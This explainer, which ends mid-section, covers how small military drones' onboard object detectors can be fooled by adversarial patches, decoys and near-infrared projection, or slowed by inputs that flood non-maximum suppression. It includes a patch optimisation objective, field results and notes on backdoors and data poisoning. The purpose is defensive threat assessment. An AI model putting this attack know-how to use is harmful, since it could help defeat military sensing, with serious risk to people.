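# Protecting machine-learning models at the tactical edge from deceptive inputs and resource exhaustion

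## What runs at the tactical edge and how it can fail

The tactical edge is where military forces operate in the field, with small computers, limited power and unreliable radio links. Drones, ground vehicles and unattended sensors there increasingly run their own machine-learning models, which are programs that have learned from examples to turn a camera image or radio signal into a label, a position or a recommendation. A mobile headquarters usually has some link to the rest of the force, while a group of drones may be able to reach only each other. In the extreme case, called disconnected operation, a device keeps working with no link to headquarters, the cloud or a central model. This can happen because an enemy jams the link, a hill blocks it, or the unit has switched its radio off.

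An enemy can attack a model at the tactical edge through its sensor, without touching the device. Some inputs make the model give a wrong answer. Others make it compute so much that a correct answer comes too late, or the battery runs down before the mission ends.

### A small drone and its computer

Suppose a small reconnaissance drone has one camera that records 30 frames per second. It searches an area, notes what vehicles are there, and reports them when it can. It carries a Jetson Orin Nano, a computer module for robots with 8 GB of memory and power settings from 7 to 25 watts. NVIDIA rates the module at 67 trillion operations per second. It measures 69.6 by 45 millimetres, shorter and narrower than a credit card.

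This is a realistic machine. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by Scaleout, which sells software for managing models on such devices, describes a drone with that module. The company tested the drone over snow in Sweden at −18 °C, where it flew without external computing and pursued a target without an operator. The figures are the vendor's own, but the design is ordinary. GovAI, an AI policy research institute, reports in *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* (2026) that the Jetson family is the most widely fielded line of chips for this kind of work.

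### One frame, from camera to decision

Software shrinks each camera frame to the detector's input size, commonly 640 by 640 pixels. A detector is a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and names them. Scaleout used YOLOv8 Nano, the smallest of a popular family of detectors that process the whole image in one pass. That pass takes nearly the same time for every frame, because the processor does the same multiplications for an empty field as for a column of trucks.

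At that image size, YOLOv8 produces 8,400 candidate boxes, each with a position and a score for each class of object. Older YOLO versions also give each box an objectness score, which is the detector's confidence that the box contains an object of any class. The detector then discards candidates that score below a confidence threshold. In an ordinary scene very few survive, typically several around each vehicle, because neighbouring parts of the network respond to the same object.

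Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicate boxes. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set share, then repeats the process with the highest-scoring box still left. From this step on, the amount of computation depends on what the picture contains. In the worst case, the software compares every box with every other. That takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* boxes, or 4,950 for a hundred boxes and about 12.5 million for five thousand. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on computing time, describes the growth as roughly quadratic in common implementations, though the actual running time also depends on the threshold, any limit on the number of boxes, and how well the software spreads the comparisons across the chip.

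The tracker links the surviving detections from frame to frame into tracks, one for each object. It predicts where each known object should now appear, matches the predictions to the new boxes, and opens a new track for any box left over. It keeps an unmatched track for a while in case the object reappears, such as a vehicle coming out from behind a tree. All the tracks it holds, including unmatched ones, form the track pool. The tracker is the first stage that keeps information from earlier frames, so a bad frame can slow the processing of the good frames after it.

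The last stage is the decision. Software on Scaleout's drone estimates the distance to a vehicle from the size of its bounding box and the known dimensions of that type of vehicle, then converts the distance into a map position. It averages the positions over successive sightings, giving more weight to the confident ones. Scaleout reports that single frames were off by 0.5 to 5 percent and that the average came within one to two metres of the true position. The drone stores the record in an onboard database, which shares it with the ground station and other drones immediately if there is a link, or later if there isn't. Averaging reduces random jitter but not an error that repeats in every frame, which is the kind a competent enemy would aim to cause.

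### Thirty-three milliseconds

At 30 frames per second, there are about 33 milliseconds for all of these steps together. Scaleout aimed for 30 milliseconds or less because position error grows with both speed and delay. At 20 metres per second, the drone flies 60 centimetres in 30 milliseconds. Scaleout reports a latency of about 30 milliseconds throughout the test.

That leaves about 3 milliseconds of slack, the gap between when a result is ready and its deadline. A deadline miss occurs when a result arrives after the rest of the system needs it. Suppose, for illustration, that NMS takes 1 of the 30 milliseconds. An input that triples the NMS time brings the frame to 32 milliseconds, which still meets the deadline, but one that multiplies it by ten brings the frame to 39 milliseconds, which misses it.

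The effect of a late frame depends on the software around the model. If every frame took 50 milliseconds to process and the drone processed them all in order, then after one second of flight the newest result would already be more than a third of a second old, and the drone would have flown about seven metres since the camera captured that frame. A drone that drops frames to keep up would get 20 fresh results a second, down from 30, which may well be enough for a reconnaissance mission.

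The detector usually shares the chip with other tasks. *NeoRacer* (2026) describes a small autonomous race car, built around the same module, that runs laser-based mapping, a YOLOv8 detector and a 30-hertz control loop at the same time. On such a machine, extra work in one task can take time from another, including the one that steers. Heat also slows processing, because a hot chip lowers its clock speed to protect itself and then takes longer on the same frame. *aerial-autonomy-stack* (2026), a framework for simulating and deploying drones, includes tests on the physical Jetson for this reason.

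### Why the drone carries its own model

A much larger model in a data centre would make fewer mistakes on a difficult picture, but the drone often cannot reach it.

In Ukraine, both sides have jammed communications links and in many cases cut front-line units off from their headquarters, according to CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*. A unit may also keep radio silence because transmissions reveal its position to the enemy. Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, conclude that when communications are intermittent or impossible, a malware defence does not work if it relies on devices sending data to a central site for analysts and powerful tools to examine. The same reasoning applies to attacks on a model, because nobody at headquarters will notice in time that the detector has started to fail.

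Even a working link may be far too slow for sending images to a remote model. The drone in *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026) had a radio uplink of about 100 kilobits per second, so a single image of 384 by 384 pixels took about 8 seconds to send. The remote model took another 1.6 to 2.8 seconds on average, for a round trip of roughly 10 seconds. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel 200 metres in that time. Sending all 30 frames each second would require a link 240 times as fast.

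A drone's size, weight and power limit which models it can run. Chips for onboard use do orders of magnitude fewer calculations than data-centre chips and have much less working memory, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out, while the more powerful chips need batteries too heavy for a small drone. *Cloud to Edge* (2026) gives power draws of 300 to 380 watts or more for one data-centre processor and 5 to 25 watts for edge hardware, and a capacity of 90 to 260 watt-hours per kilogram for drone batteries. An hour of computing at 25 watts therefore drains about 100 to 280 grams of battery. At 300 watts it would drain 1.2 to 3.3 kilograms, which may be more than the rest of the drone weighs.

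Intermediate computers are available, but they add weight and draw more power. The older Jetson AGX Xavier draws up to 30 watts and weighs about 650 grams with its heat sink and casing, and *Real Time Local Wind Inference for Robust Autonomous Navigation* (2026) places it on aircraft of 5 to 10 kilograms. Memory often runs out first. In *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation*, the 8 GB Orin Nano could not hold the vision model, the language model and the navigation software at the same time, so the developers moved to a 16 GB module. The Orin Nano 2, due in the first half of 2027, will not ease this limit much, because NVIDIA (2026) promises twice the inference performance but the same 8 GB of memory.

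Developers respond by choosing small models and compressing them. *Resource-Constrained UAV-Based Weed Detection for Site-Specific Management on Edge Devices* (2026), a farming study with much the same engineering problem, used small and medium detectors to save flight time and ran them with 16-bit numbers on three Jetson boards.

According to GovAI, armies face a trade-off between a drone's abilities and its dependence on outside computing. The most sophisticated models will probably need computers outside the drone, connected by a link that an enemy can jam or exploit. Small models on the drone avoid the link and can be fast, but they cannot handle many complex battlefield tasks and decisions. GovAI expects armies to use both, with sophisticated autonomy coming first from remote computers and small numbers of large, expensive aircraft, while cheap mass-produced drones have less autonomy.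 It estimates that systems as capable as today's best models are at least one to three years from fitting on most drones. This estimate covers only what a drone can physically carry; speed and performance on drone tasks would also have to improve. For now, then, a small drone's defenses must protect a small, fast detector that has no larger model to check its work.

### Wrong answers and late answers

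Security researchers distinguish between a model's integrity and its availability. In a slide presentation, Vassilev says that an integrity violation causes incorrect output, while an availability breakdown disrupts "timely and reliable access" to the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology for attacks on models.

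A deceptive input is anything placed in front of a sensor to make the model give a wrong output, which makes it an attack on integrity. It can be an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern computed to make a model err when the pattern is in view. It can also be a decoy, a false object or signal that imitates a real target but is not computed against any particular model. Either can cause a drone to miss a truck, report one that is not there, or classify a truck as a bus.

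A latency attack is an input that makes a model use far more time or energy than a normal input of the same size, for example by filling NMS or the track pool with objects that do not exist. The usual measure is the amplification factor, which is the time or energy used under attack divided by the amount used on comparable normal inputs. The drone's final list of vehicles may still be correct. Gu and colleagues stress that attackers often intend this, and that a monitor that checks only the quality of the answers may miss the attack.

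In practice, the two kinds of failure overlap. In the survey's example, a vehicle controller that registers a pedestrian one second late may be no better than one that misses the pedestrian entirely. A device can also fail on availability without being attacked. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) reports tests of small language models on a drone's computer, where three of the four specialised decision models never answered a question, for three different reasons unrelated to their size. A model that did run was 12 to 17 times slower than on a Mac. Attributing a late answer to an attack therefore requires first knowing how late answers are when there is no attack.

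A device's fallback is what it does when its model appears unreliable or cannot produce a result in time. A drone might hold its position, fly home on a simpler controller, or mark its reports as unreliable. The choice of fallback matters as much as the delay, because an enemy who knows that the drone turns back after ten late frames can force it to turn back by delaying ten frames.

### Neither jamming nor flooding

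Radio jamming also makes systems unavailable, but by disrupting the radio link. The drone's processor keeps working, so a drone that carries its own model can continue its mission. In a network flood, the attacker sends so many requests or packets that bandwidth, connection tables or server sockets run out. Defenders respond with rate limits, filters and spare capacity.

A latency attack uses up computation and energy by increasing the work that each input causes. One well-formed image of ordinary size is enough to delay a frame. The camera still delivers 30 frames a second, each with the same number of pixels, so a filter on rate or size does not detect the attack. Gu and colleagues compare it to an older attack on conventional software, in which a short, harmless-looking piece of text makes a pattern-matching program try an enormous number of combinations.

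Switching off the radio protects the drone from network flooding but not from this attack, because a reconnaissance drone has to keep its camera pointed at ground the enemy controls. One slow frame is rarely a disaster, so the attack usually works only if the pattern stays in view or its effects build up in a queue or in the track pool.

A crowded car park can slow a frame without any attack, because the processor has to work through many genuine boxes during NMS. That is one argument for limiting the work whatever its cause. An admission cap limits how many items may enter a computationally heavy stage, such as how many boxes go into NMS. An emission cap limits how many results may leave a stage after its work is done. If the drone reports only its twenty most confident detections, that emission cap saves radio time and shortens the operator's list, but the processor has already done the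 work.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and learned parameters and can calculate which change to an image will do the most harm. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most observe how the model behaves. Gu and colleagues add a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the type of model but not its exact parameters.

An attacker without access to the drone's own model can build an attack against a similar one and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the drone's model. Some black-box methods use only the time the model takes to respond.

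An adaptive attack is one that the attacker has redesigned with knowledge of the defence. Stopping a patch made by someone who had access to the filter while designing it is a harder test of the filter than stopping every known patch, which is fairly easy.

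## Working out which attacks an enemy could mount

A team with one drone design and a small budget can't defend against every attack in the research literature, so it has to decide which ones an enemy would bother to mount. It can make most of these decisions by asking four questions. What can the enemy place before the sensors or send to the device? What does the enemy know about the model? How do the attack's expense and difficulty compare with those of ordinary concealment? How much would a wrong or late answer harm the unit? Asking them in this order saves effort because the first question can rule out some attacks immediately. For example, a drone with no microphone needs no defence against hostile audio.

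Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) propose a similar list in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the US research organisation RAND. Their list starts with whether the enemy wants to interfere with the mission and ends with the cost of each countermeasure to the defender.

### What the enemy can show it or send it

| Channel | What the enemy has to do | Access before deployment? |
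|---|---|---|
| Printed or painted pattern | Put it where the camera will look | No |
| Projected light | Throw a pattern onto a surface in view | No |
| Message from another vehicle | Join or imitate the drone's radio network | No, but it takes a captured radio or its keys |
| Text or audio | Put words where a language model or speech recogniser will take them in | No |
| Poisoned training data | Slip altered examples into the training set | Yes |
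| Altered weights | Edit or replace the finished model | Yes, or a way into later updates |

An attacker who changes a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, changes its behaviour. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024), a legal study of countermeasures against military AI, distinguishes deceptive inputs, which need no access to the system, from poisoning, which needs some.

An enemy may need only slight access to corrupt a model's training data. It may leave doctored pictures on the internet for a careless developer to collect. Developers also hand labelling to outsiders. Kwik notes that the Pentagon used gig workers to label images for a drone project. The worst result is a backdoor, a hidden response that the enemy trains into the model and later sets off with a chosen trigger. The model passes its ordinary tests because testers don't show it the trigger. If every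 drone in a fleet runs the same model, one trigger works on all of them.

Much of the research assumes that the attacker can edit the pixels after the camera has recorded them, a channel missing from the table. Zhang and colleagues exclude it because the attacker would first have to break into the defender's computers, and an intruder who has done that can do more destructive things than alter pictures. That seems right for a drone whose camera is wired to its own processor, so many published success rates are for an attack that such a drone will probably never face.

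Audio attacks that work on files can fail when the sound is transmitted. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that adds faint static to a recording so that software transcribes "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". It worked on files, but when they sent clips over a small radio, noise spoiled the transcription of both altered and unaltered clips. Later methods worked through the air, though mostly in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

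### What the enemy knows about the model

Inside knowledge helps an attacker, though less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues trained a small image classifier that was right 73 percent of the time, then attacked it with five different levels of knowledge. An attacker with the complete model cut its accuracy to 8 percent. Accuracy fell to 15 percent when the attacker knew only the design, and to 16 percent when the attacker knew only the training data. An attacker who knew neither had to develop the attack on an imitation of the model, but still cut accuracy to 18 percent.

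This was a toy experiment in which the images were 32 pixels wide and the attacker could change every pixel. Both sides also used images from the same collection, which may have made the imitation unrealistically good. But any of those results would make a classifier useless, so secrecy alone is a weak defence.

A deployed model is also hard to keep secret. In August 2026 The Insider, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that researchers had examined a Jetson Orin module from the wreckage of Russian drones. Its data was unencrypted and included terrain images and code listing the kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also describes the object-recognition code as readable. Neither account shows that anyone recovered the weights. But a device that works without a link has to store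 its model, so if the rest of its storage is unencrypted, a defender should assume that the weights are too. Even without the weights, the terrain images and list of target types would give an enemy a good start on building an imitation of the model.

Capture does not always reveal this much. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, Russian forces took apart a Hornet, an American-made strike drone that Ukraine uses, but reportedly did not obtain the software that makes it work. The article attributes the drone's advantage to that software. It is evidence that a design can stay secret after capture, but it does not explain what kept the software out of Russian hands.

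The chips are not secret. Jetsons are in use in China and Russia as well as the West, according to GovAI. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) documents one in a cruise missile, and Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports them in several types of strike weapon. A module costs several hundred dollars, and NVIDIA told the New York Times that it cannot track each one through resellers. An enemy who owns the same module learns nothing from it about the model's weights, but can time inputs on the right hardware, which matters more for a latency attack than for a deceptive one.

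A developer who needs a small detector usually takes one with openly published weights, such as YOLOv8 Nano, and trains it further on pictures of the vehicles that matter. The enemy can download the same weights, and so starts in a grey-box position, knowing the design and most of the learned structure but not the final adjustments. The enemy may get those from a single lost drone. GovAI mentions the same risk for leading AI companies, which may refuse to let their models run on devices in combat zones for fear that someone will steal the weights.

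An article in The Forge, a website of Australia's Department of Defence, proposes that Australian forces use intelligence work to understand and manipulate the design and training data of an enemy's algorithms. A defender should expect the same interest from an enemy.

### When the enemy has to guess

However, there is evidence that attacks often fail on models they were not made for. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) ran four attacks against seven detectors under the same conditions. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a detector finds and names objects. They conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to detectors built on transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, which relates every part of an input to every other part.

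The detail is less comforting. These are the results for the strongest attack, which distorts the features a network uses to recognise objects, when the attacker built it on YOLOv3, an older convolutional detector:

| Detector attacked | Network that extracts the features | Normal score | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Transformer (Swin-L) | 89.6 | 27.3% |
| YOLOX-l | Convolutional | 87.5 | 84.3% |
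| Mask R-CNN | Transformer (Swin-T) | 86.9 | 85.5% |
| DETR | Convolutional (ResNet-50), with a transformer after it | 80.3 | 89.5% |

Only DINO kept most of its score. DETR, which also uses a transformer, lost about nine tenths of its score, and a Mask R-CNN with a smaller version of DINO's feature extractor lost roughly as much. When the attacker built the attack on that Mask R-CNN, DINO's loss rose to 40.2 percent. DINO's resistance may therefore have more to do with its size and strength, and with how little it resembled the attacker's practice models, than with transformers in general. A small drone is unlikely to have room for a detector that large. Its YOLOv8 is much closer to YOLOX, which lost 84 percent.

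Winter and colleagues' benchmark tested only digital changes spread over the whole image. It left out patches and physical attacks because lighting, printing and camera angle are hard to standardise. The strongest attack needed 44 seconds of computing per image, which is too slow to alter live images of a truck from a moving camera. One of the four attacks fills the detector with phantom objects to slow it down, but the comparison scored the accuracy of the answers, so it does not show whether an attack that slows one detector would also slow another.

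They also found that a small change in conditions can ruin an attack. An early attack cut YOLOv3's score from 78.7 to 1.9 when the attacker had the exact copy being attacked, but only from 75.8 to 59.5 on another programmer's version of the model. A recent attack reduced a detector's score to 13, but the score recovered to 67 when they resized the altered picture to its original dimensions. Knowing a model's name is therefore not necessarily enough for an enemy to attack it successfully, at least with attacks as fragile as these two.

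### Whether a net would be cheaper

The best-known argument that defenders worry too much comes from a 2022 RAND study. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects posed less risk to the US military than academic work implied, because they required too much knowledge, were hard to deliver, and a conventional alternative was usually cheaper and better.

The study's main evidence came from a field test in which a Jeep with printed patches on it drove around a stretch of high desert while a drone filmed from as high as 400 feet. Three detectors then processed the video, and the attacker had complete knowledge of each one. Patches added digitally had cut detection nearly to zero. The printed patches disrupted the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The study estimated that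 a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against surveillance aircraft, which watch from much farther away.

The study's second argument was that good software could build a track of a moving vehicle from the few frames in which its patch fails. At 30 frames per second, a patch that works in 99 frames out of 100 still fails once every 3.3 seconds on average.

The clearest comparison of attacks by the effort they require was in audio. Speaker-identification software was right 82 percent of the time on clean recordings. The sophisticated attack cut this to 70 percent, while simply lowering the sampling rate cut it to 32 percent. The comparison was not quite fair, because the sophisticated attack was designed to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. Even so, an enemy who needs results quickly will lower the sampling rate because it is the simpler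 method.

For a small drone in late 2026, the knowledge requirement has weakened, for the reasons already given. But the printed patches failed at altitude even though the attacker had full knowledge, so capturing a drone would not remove the cause of that failure.

RAND's judgement that patches on the roof of a moving vehicle are infeasible looks too strong against a small drone, mainly because the drone flies far lower than the aircraft in RAND's scenario. If apparent size were all that mattered, a pattern one metre wide that works at 30 metres would need to be a little over three metres wide at 100 metres, which would nearly fit on a truck's canvas cover. Angle, dirt, folds and shadow would still make the attack harder, as would the size of the pattern needed at the Hornet's usual 300 to 500 metres.

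The argument from time assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, according to a note in the study. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and errors will cluster. Even if errors were independent, a tracker that drops a vehicle after one second without a match would rarely connect two detections 3.3 seconds apart. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 66 metres in that time.

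The study also gave its defender three kinds of sensor (camera, radar and radio interception) and a human to review detections. A patch that fools a camera does not affect radar, but the small drone has only a camera and, when its link is down, no human reviewer. The study looked only at attacks that hide objects. It left decoys and false detections for later work and did not consider attacks on computing time. According to the study, the risk could change. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has since set up a programme called SABER to test battlefield AI against attacks under realistic conditions.

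The premise that enemies have cheaper alternatives has held up best over time. A camouflage net or a shed hides a truck from people as well as from every detector, and an enemy can use an inexpensive decoy without knowing the model's weights.

Published code has demonstrably made these attacks easier to mount. Winter and colleagues chose their four attacks partly because anyone can download them, and they list public code for a patch that hides cars from drones. Someone still has to adapt the code, print the result and test it outdoors, and the Jeep experiment suggests that the outdoor work takes most of the effort. It is plausible that AI coding tools now let unskilled people build these attacks, but the evidence is thin. GovAI urges AI companies to watch how US adversaries use coding agents to develop drones, which is a different activity, and it does not show that such agents have made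 attacks on detectors easier or cheaper.

### What a wrong or late answer would cost

The same error can be trivial or disastrous depending on how the model's output is used. Shaza Arif, writing in The Forge in 2025, lists misdirected strikes, fire on friendly troops and unintended escalation among the possible results of attacks on military models. An error by a drone that picks its own target could cause any of these without the several human decisions that would come first if the drone only drew a map.

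Kwik describes a strategy in which an enemy lowers a system's accuracy at random until its owner stops trusting it and withdraws it. This is easier than steering the system towards a chosen mistake, and the unit loses the whole system, perhaps across the fleet. Delays could also lead the owner to withdraw it.

No treaty specifically addresses who is responsible when a countermeasure diverts a strike into the wrong building. Under the general law of armed conflict, deceiving an enemy's equipment is normally a lawful ruse, such as using smoke against a laser-guided bomb. If the bomb then hits a house, the side that dropped it is still the attacker and had to take every feasible precaution to protect the civilians inside.

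Kwik argues that responsibility for the attack should pass to the person behind the countermeasure if they could reasonably foresee the harm. Someone who hands out patterned bags at a market so that a gun turret fires on the shoppers is clearly the attacker. Someone who makes a weapon waste its ammunition on whatever is nearby may also be an attacker, and is more likely to be one in a city than in an open field. Hiding one's own soldiers usually isn't an attack because it makes violence less likely, although Kwik allows for a broader definition that includes serious damage to the enemy's military capacity. A backdoor is the most likely to count as an attack, since the person who plants it controls when and where the error occurs. Poisoned data is less likely to count, because months may pass before anyone uses the model, in circumstances the poisoner could not predict.

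This goes further than the *Oslo Manual*, a non-binding statement of the law by a group of experts. Under the manual, responsibility shifts to an intruder who chooses the target, or who intends to hit civilians or cause indiscriminate strikes. If the intruder merely foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, the attacker's duties appear to stay with the weapon's owner. Kwik objects that the owner may be unable to notice a hidden pattern in time, in which case neither side would weigh the danger to civilians.

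Either way, the owner must still monitor the system, step in when it endangers civilians, and make it reasonably resistant to attack. Kwik limits these duties to attacks that the owner could foresee and identify. Once a unit's threat assessment lists printed patterns as a likely threat, the unit can hardly argue later that it did not foresee such an attack.

### The four questions for the small drone

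The reconnaissance drone, with its one camera and small detector, carries no weapon and only reports the vehicles it finds.

The enemy can attack mainly by placing nets, decoys, and printed or painted patterns on the ground. Projecting light is possible at dusk or at night, but it requires a projector near the target and gives away the operator's position. Text and audio attacks won't work because the drone has no language model or microphone. Drones of this type share their records, so the enemy could use a captured one to send false sightings whenever the radio is on. Whether the enemy could poison the training data or alter the weights depends on where the developers got their pictures and who can sign an update. The team can check both before the first flight.

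The enemy knows the board and the public starting weights from the beginning. Once a drone is lost over enemy territory, the team should assume that the enemy has the final weights too, unless the team has encrypted the storage and tested that the encryption survives capture. With those weights, the enemy could mount white-box attacks on every other drone running the same model.

An enemy would compare the expense and effort of each attack with those of the alternatives. A camouflage net is a better way to hide a parked truck than an adversarial pattern. A pattern becomes attractive for a vehicle that has to keep moving under a low-flying drone. It is also attractive for making the drone report trucks that don't exist, though plain decoys can do that too. A latency attack has no counterpart in ordinary concealment, so the enemy would weigh it against jamming the drone or shooting it down,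 which are both proven methods, and against parking many real vehicles close together.

**What harm would an error do?** A missed truck leaves a gap in the map, which a second pass from another angle may fill. A false detection wastes a second look, or a fire mission if nobody checks. Late frames do little harm while the drone can skip some of them, but the sortie is lost if enough of them send the drone home. Given these answers, the team should spend first on countering decoys and false reports, then on encrypting the storage, then on countering patterns that work at the height the drone flies. It should time the detector on crowded scenes before paying for any special defence against latency attacks. If headquarters later lets the drone's reports direct artillery without a human check, a false detection becomes much more serious, and the team has to redo the assessment.

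## How deceptive inputs make a model miss or invent objects

An object detector combines the pixels of an image with millions of learned weights to produce a score for whether a car is present, and each pixel raises or lowers that score a little. The pixels of a windscreen, a roof edge and a shadow normally add up to a high score. An adversarial patch, such as a blotchy sheet on the car's roof, adds pixels that lower the score, so the detector can miss a car that is still obvious to a person.

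### The objective behind a printed patch

To compute a patch, an attacker adjusts its colours until the detector's scores are wrong, keeping the detector's weights fixed. The process resembles training, except that developers adjust the weights to get correct scores on fixed pictures. Computing a patch directly requires white-box knowledge of the detector.

The attacker has to push down the highest score, because the detector reports a vehicle if any of the candidate boxes around it passes the threshold. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, write the objective for a patch *P* as:

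*L*(*P*) = max *S*(*P*) + *δ* · NPS(*P*) + *γ* · TV(*P*)

*S*(*P*) is the set of objectness scores that the detector gives its candidate boxes when the patch is in the picture. The attacker tries to minimise *L*. NPS, the non-printability score, adds up how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour a printer can produce. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for fine speckle and low for broad areas of one colour. The constants *δ* and *γ* set how much weight these two terms get relative to the objectness scores.

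Smoothing the patch helped even in tests on a computer, where the pattern was not printed. Woo and Lee's patches lowered objectness by 33 percent on average without the smoothness term, and by about 80 percent with moderate smoothing. With the heaviest smoothing, the patch was nearly a single colour and the reduction fell to 47 percent. Smoothing probably helped because a car seen from above fills few pixels, so fine speckle averages out to grey.

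An attacker can also raise scores where there is no object, which causes false detections. Enough of them can clutter the map and slow the processor. The small drone's YOLOv8 has no separate objectness score, so an attacker who wanted to hide a truck from it would have to lower its scores for vehicle classes instead.

### On the roof or on the ground

Woo and Lee attacked YOLOv3 after training it on everyday photographs and then on more than 25,000 overhead pictures of cars. Their attacker knew everything about the model, including its weights. They tried a patch on the car's roof, three strips on the ground around the car, and two strips along its sides. For the digital tests, they inserted the patches into street pictures taken from about 40 metres up. They measured mean average precision, which was 56.2 with no patch, and average objectness reduction, which is the average share of its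 original objectness score that a car loses. They repeated everything with patches of random colours.

| Position | Objectness reduction, computed patch | Objectness reduction, random patch | Precision, computed patch | Precision, random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 72.6% | 29.1% | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| Around the car | 85.5% | 20.7% | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Both sides | 67.4% | 15.7% | 10.9 | 39.7 |

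Woo and Lee conclude that the strips around the car worked best, since they lowered objectness by 85.51 percent. The strips work without touching the car because the detector also relies on the surroundings, such as the texture of the road and the contrast at the car's edge. Measured by precision, however, the roof patch did slightly better. The two measures differ because, if the threshold is 0.25, the detector misses a car whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.2 just as it misses one whose score falls to 0.02.

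A roof patch of random colours lowered precision from 56.2 to 20.0, which is 36 of the 50 points lost with the computed patch. Most of the loss in precision on the roof therefore came from covering the car with something colourful, which an enemy with no knowledge of the model could do with a tarpaulin. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the computed patterns rather than to simple covering, which is right for objectness but not for precision with roof patches.

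The study also concludes that simulating rain, fog and snow while computing the patch did not make it stronger. That is true when strength is measured by objectness, but the weather-trained patches reduced precision more in all six comparisons, in both clear pictures and simulated bad weather. The study therefore gives defenders no good reason to assume that patches are a threat only in clear weather.

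### Paper patches outdoors

Woo and Lee take their field results from *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) and follow its design closely. Du and colleagues printed a roof patch of 119 by 84 centimetres and ground strips 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Three cars carried the patches. They recorded 5,225 frames of the street and 2,126 of the car park, with and without patches.

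They measured an objectness score ratio, which is a car's average score in frames with the patch divided by its average score in frames without it. A ratio of 1 means the patch had no effect, and a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

| Camera height | Car | Roof patch, moving | Roof patch, parked in sun | Roof patch, parked in shade | Ground strips, parked in sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | Grey | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.255 | 0.429 |
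| 40 m | White | 0.286 | 0.285 | 0.197 | 0.748 |
| 60 m | Grey | – | 0.509 | – | – |
| 60 m | White | – | 0.746 | – | – |
| 60 m | Blue | – | – | 0.208 | – |

At 40 metres the roof patches beat the ground strips every time. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof patch being fixed in one place on the car, while the effect of ground strips depends on exact spacing, shadows and the angle of view. That seems plausible. The roof patches also worked on moving cars, which a net can't hide.

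Woo and Lee's range of 0.197 to 0.343 for roof patches covers only the street. From 60 metres, two of the three patches were much weaker. The third worked very well, but it was on the only blue car and in the only shaded space, so the test can't separate the effects of colour and light.

Suppose a car normally scores 0.80. At a ratio of 0.197 its score falls to 0.16, and at 0.343 it falls to 0.27. A detector with a threshold of 0.25 would miss the car at the first ratio and detect it at the second. With the threshold of 0.5 that Du and colleagues used, it would miss the car at both. At 60 metres, the score of a grey car with the same normal score would fall to 0.41 and that of a white one to 0.60, so the detector would find both cars with a threshold of 0.25 but only the white one with a threshold of 0.5.

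A defender could therefore recover some hidden vehicles by lowering the threshold, but the detector would then report more bushes and sheds as trucks, and more candidate boxes would reach NMS. An average also doesn't show how the scores vary from frame to frame. A car that averages 0.27 might score close to 0.27 in every frame, or it might score 0.80 in a third of the frames and almost nothing in the rest. In the second case, a tracker could probably keep following it.

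Several features of the test favoured the attacker. Du and colleagues gave the attacker white-box knowledge, as Woo and Lee did. They also computed each patch from hundreds of pictures of the place where they would test it, taken from the same height as the test footage. An army would lack both advantages if it didn't know the drone's detection model or where its truck would meet the drone. The detector was also mediocre, with a precision of 50 out of 100 on its own test pictures.

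The field test also had no random patch for comparison. In Du and colleagues' digital tests of the car park, a random roof patch lowered objectness by 51 percent on average. Outdoors, the computed patches lowered it by 49 percent on the grey car and 25 percent on the white one. The conditions differ too much for a strict comparison, but a good part of the field effect may well have come from having a large sheet of coloured paper on the roof.

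These patches worked from much higher than the roughly 30 metres at which the patches on RAND's Jeep failed, so height alone doesn't set the limit. The number of pixels the pattern fills matters more, and it depends on the height, the lens, the sensor and the size of the print. With the same camera, Du and colleagues' roof patch would have to be about 5.9 by 4.2 metres, wider than a truck, to look as large from 300 metres as it did from 60.

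### Patterns in infrared light and heat

Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which lies just beyond red and is invisible to people. A filter can block it, but Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, report that most modern cars lack one, partly because it worsens vision in poor light. They shone an infrared torch through a printed film onto traffic signs, using equipment that cost less than $50. They assumed an attacker who did not know the model's weights but could submit pictures to it and see its scores.

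The aim was to make the camera read a particular wrong sign. In a conference presentation of the work, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) give these success rates:

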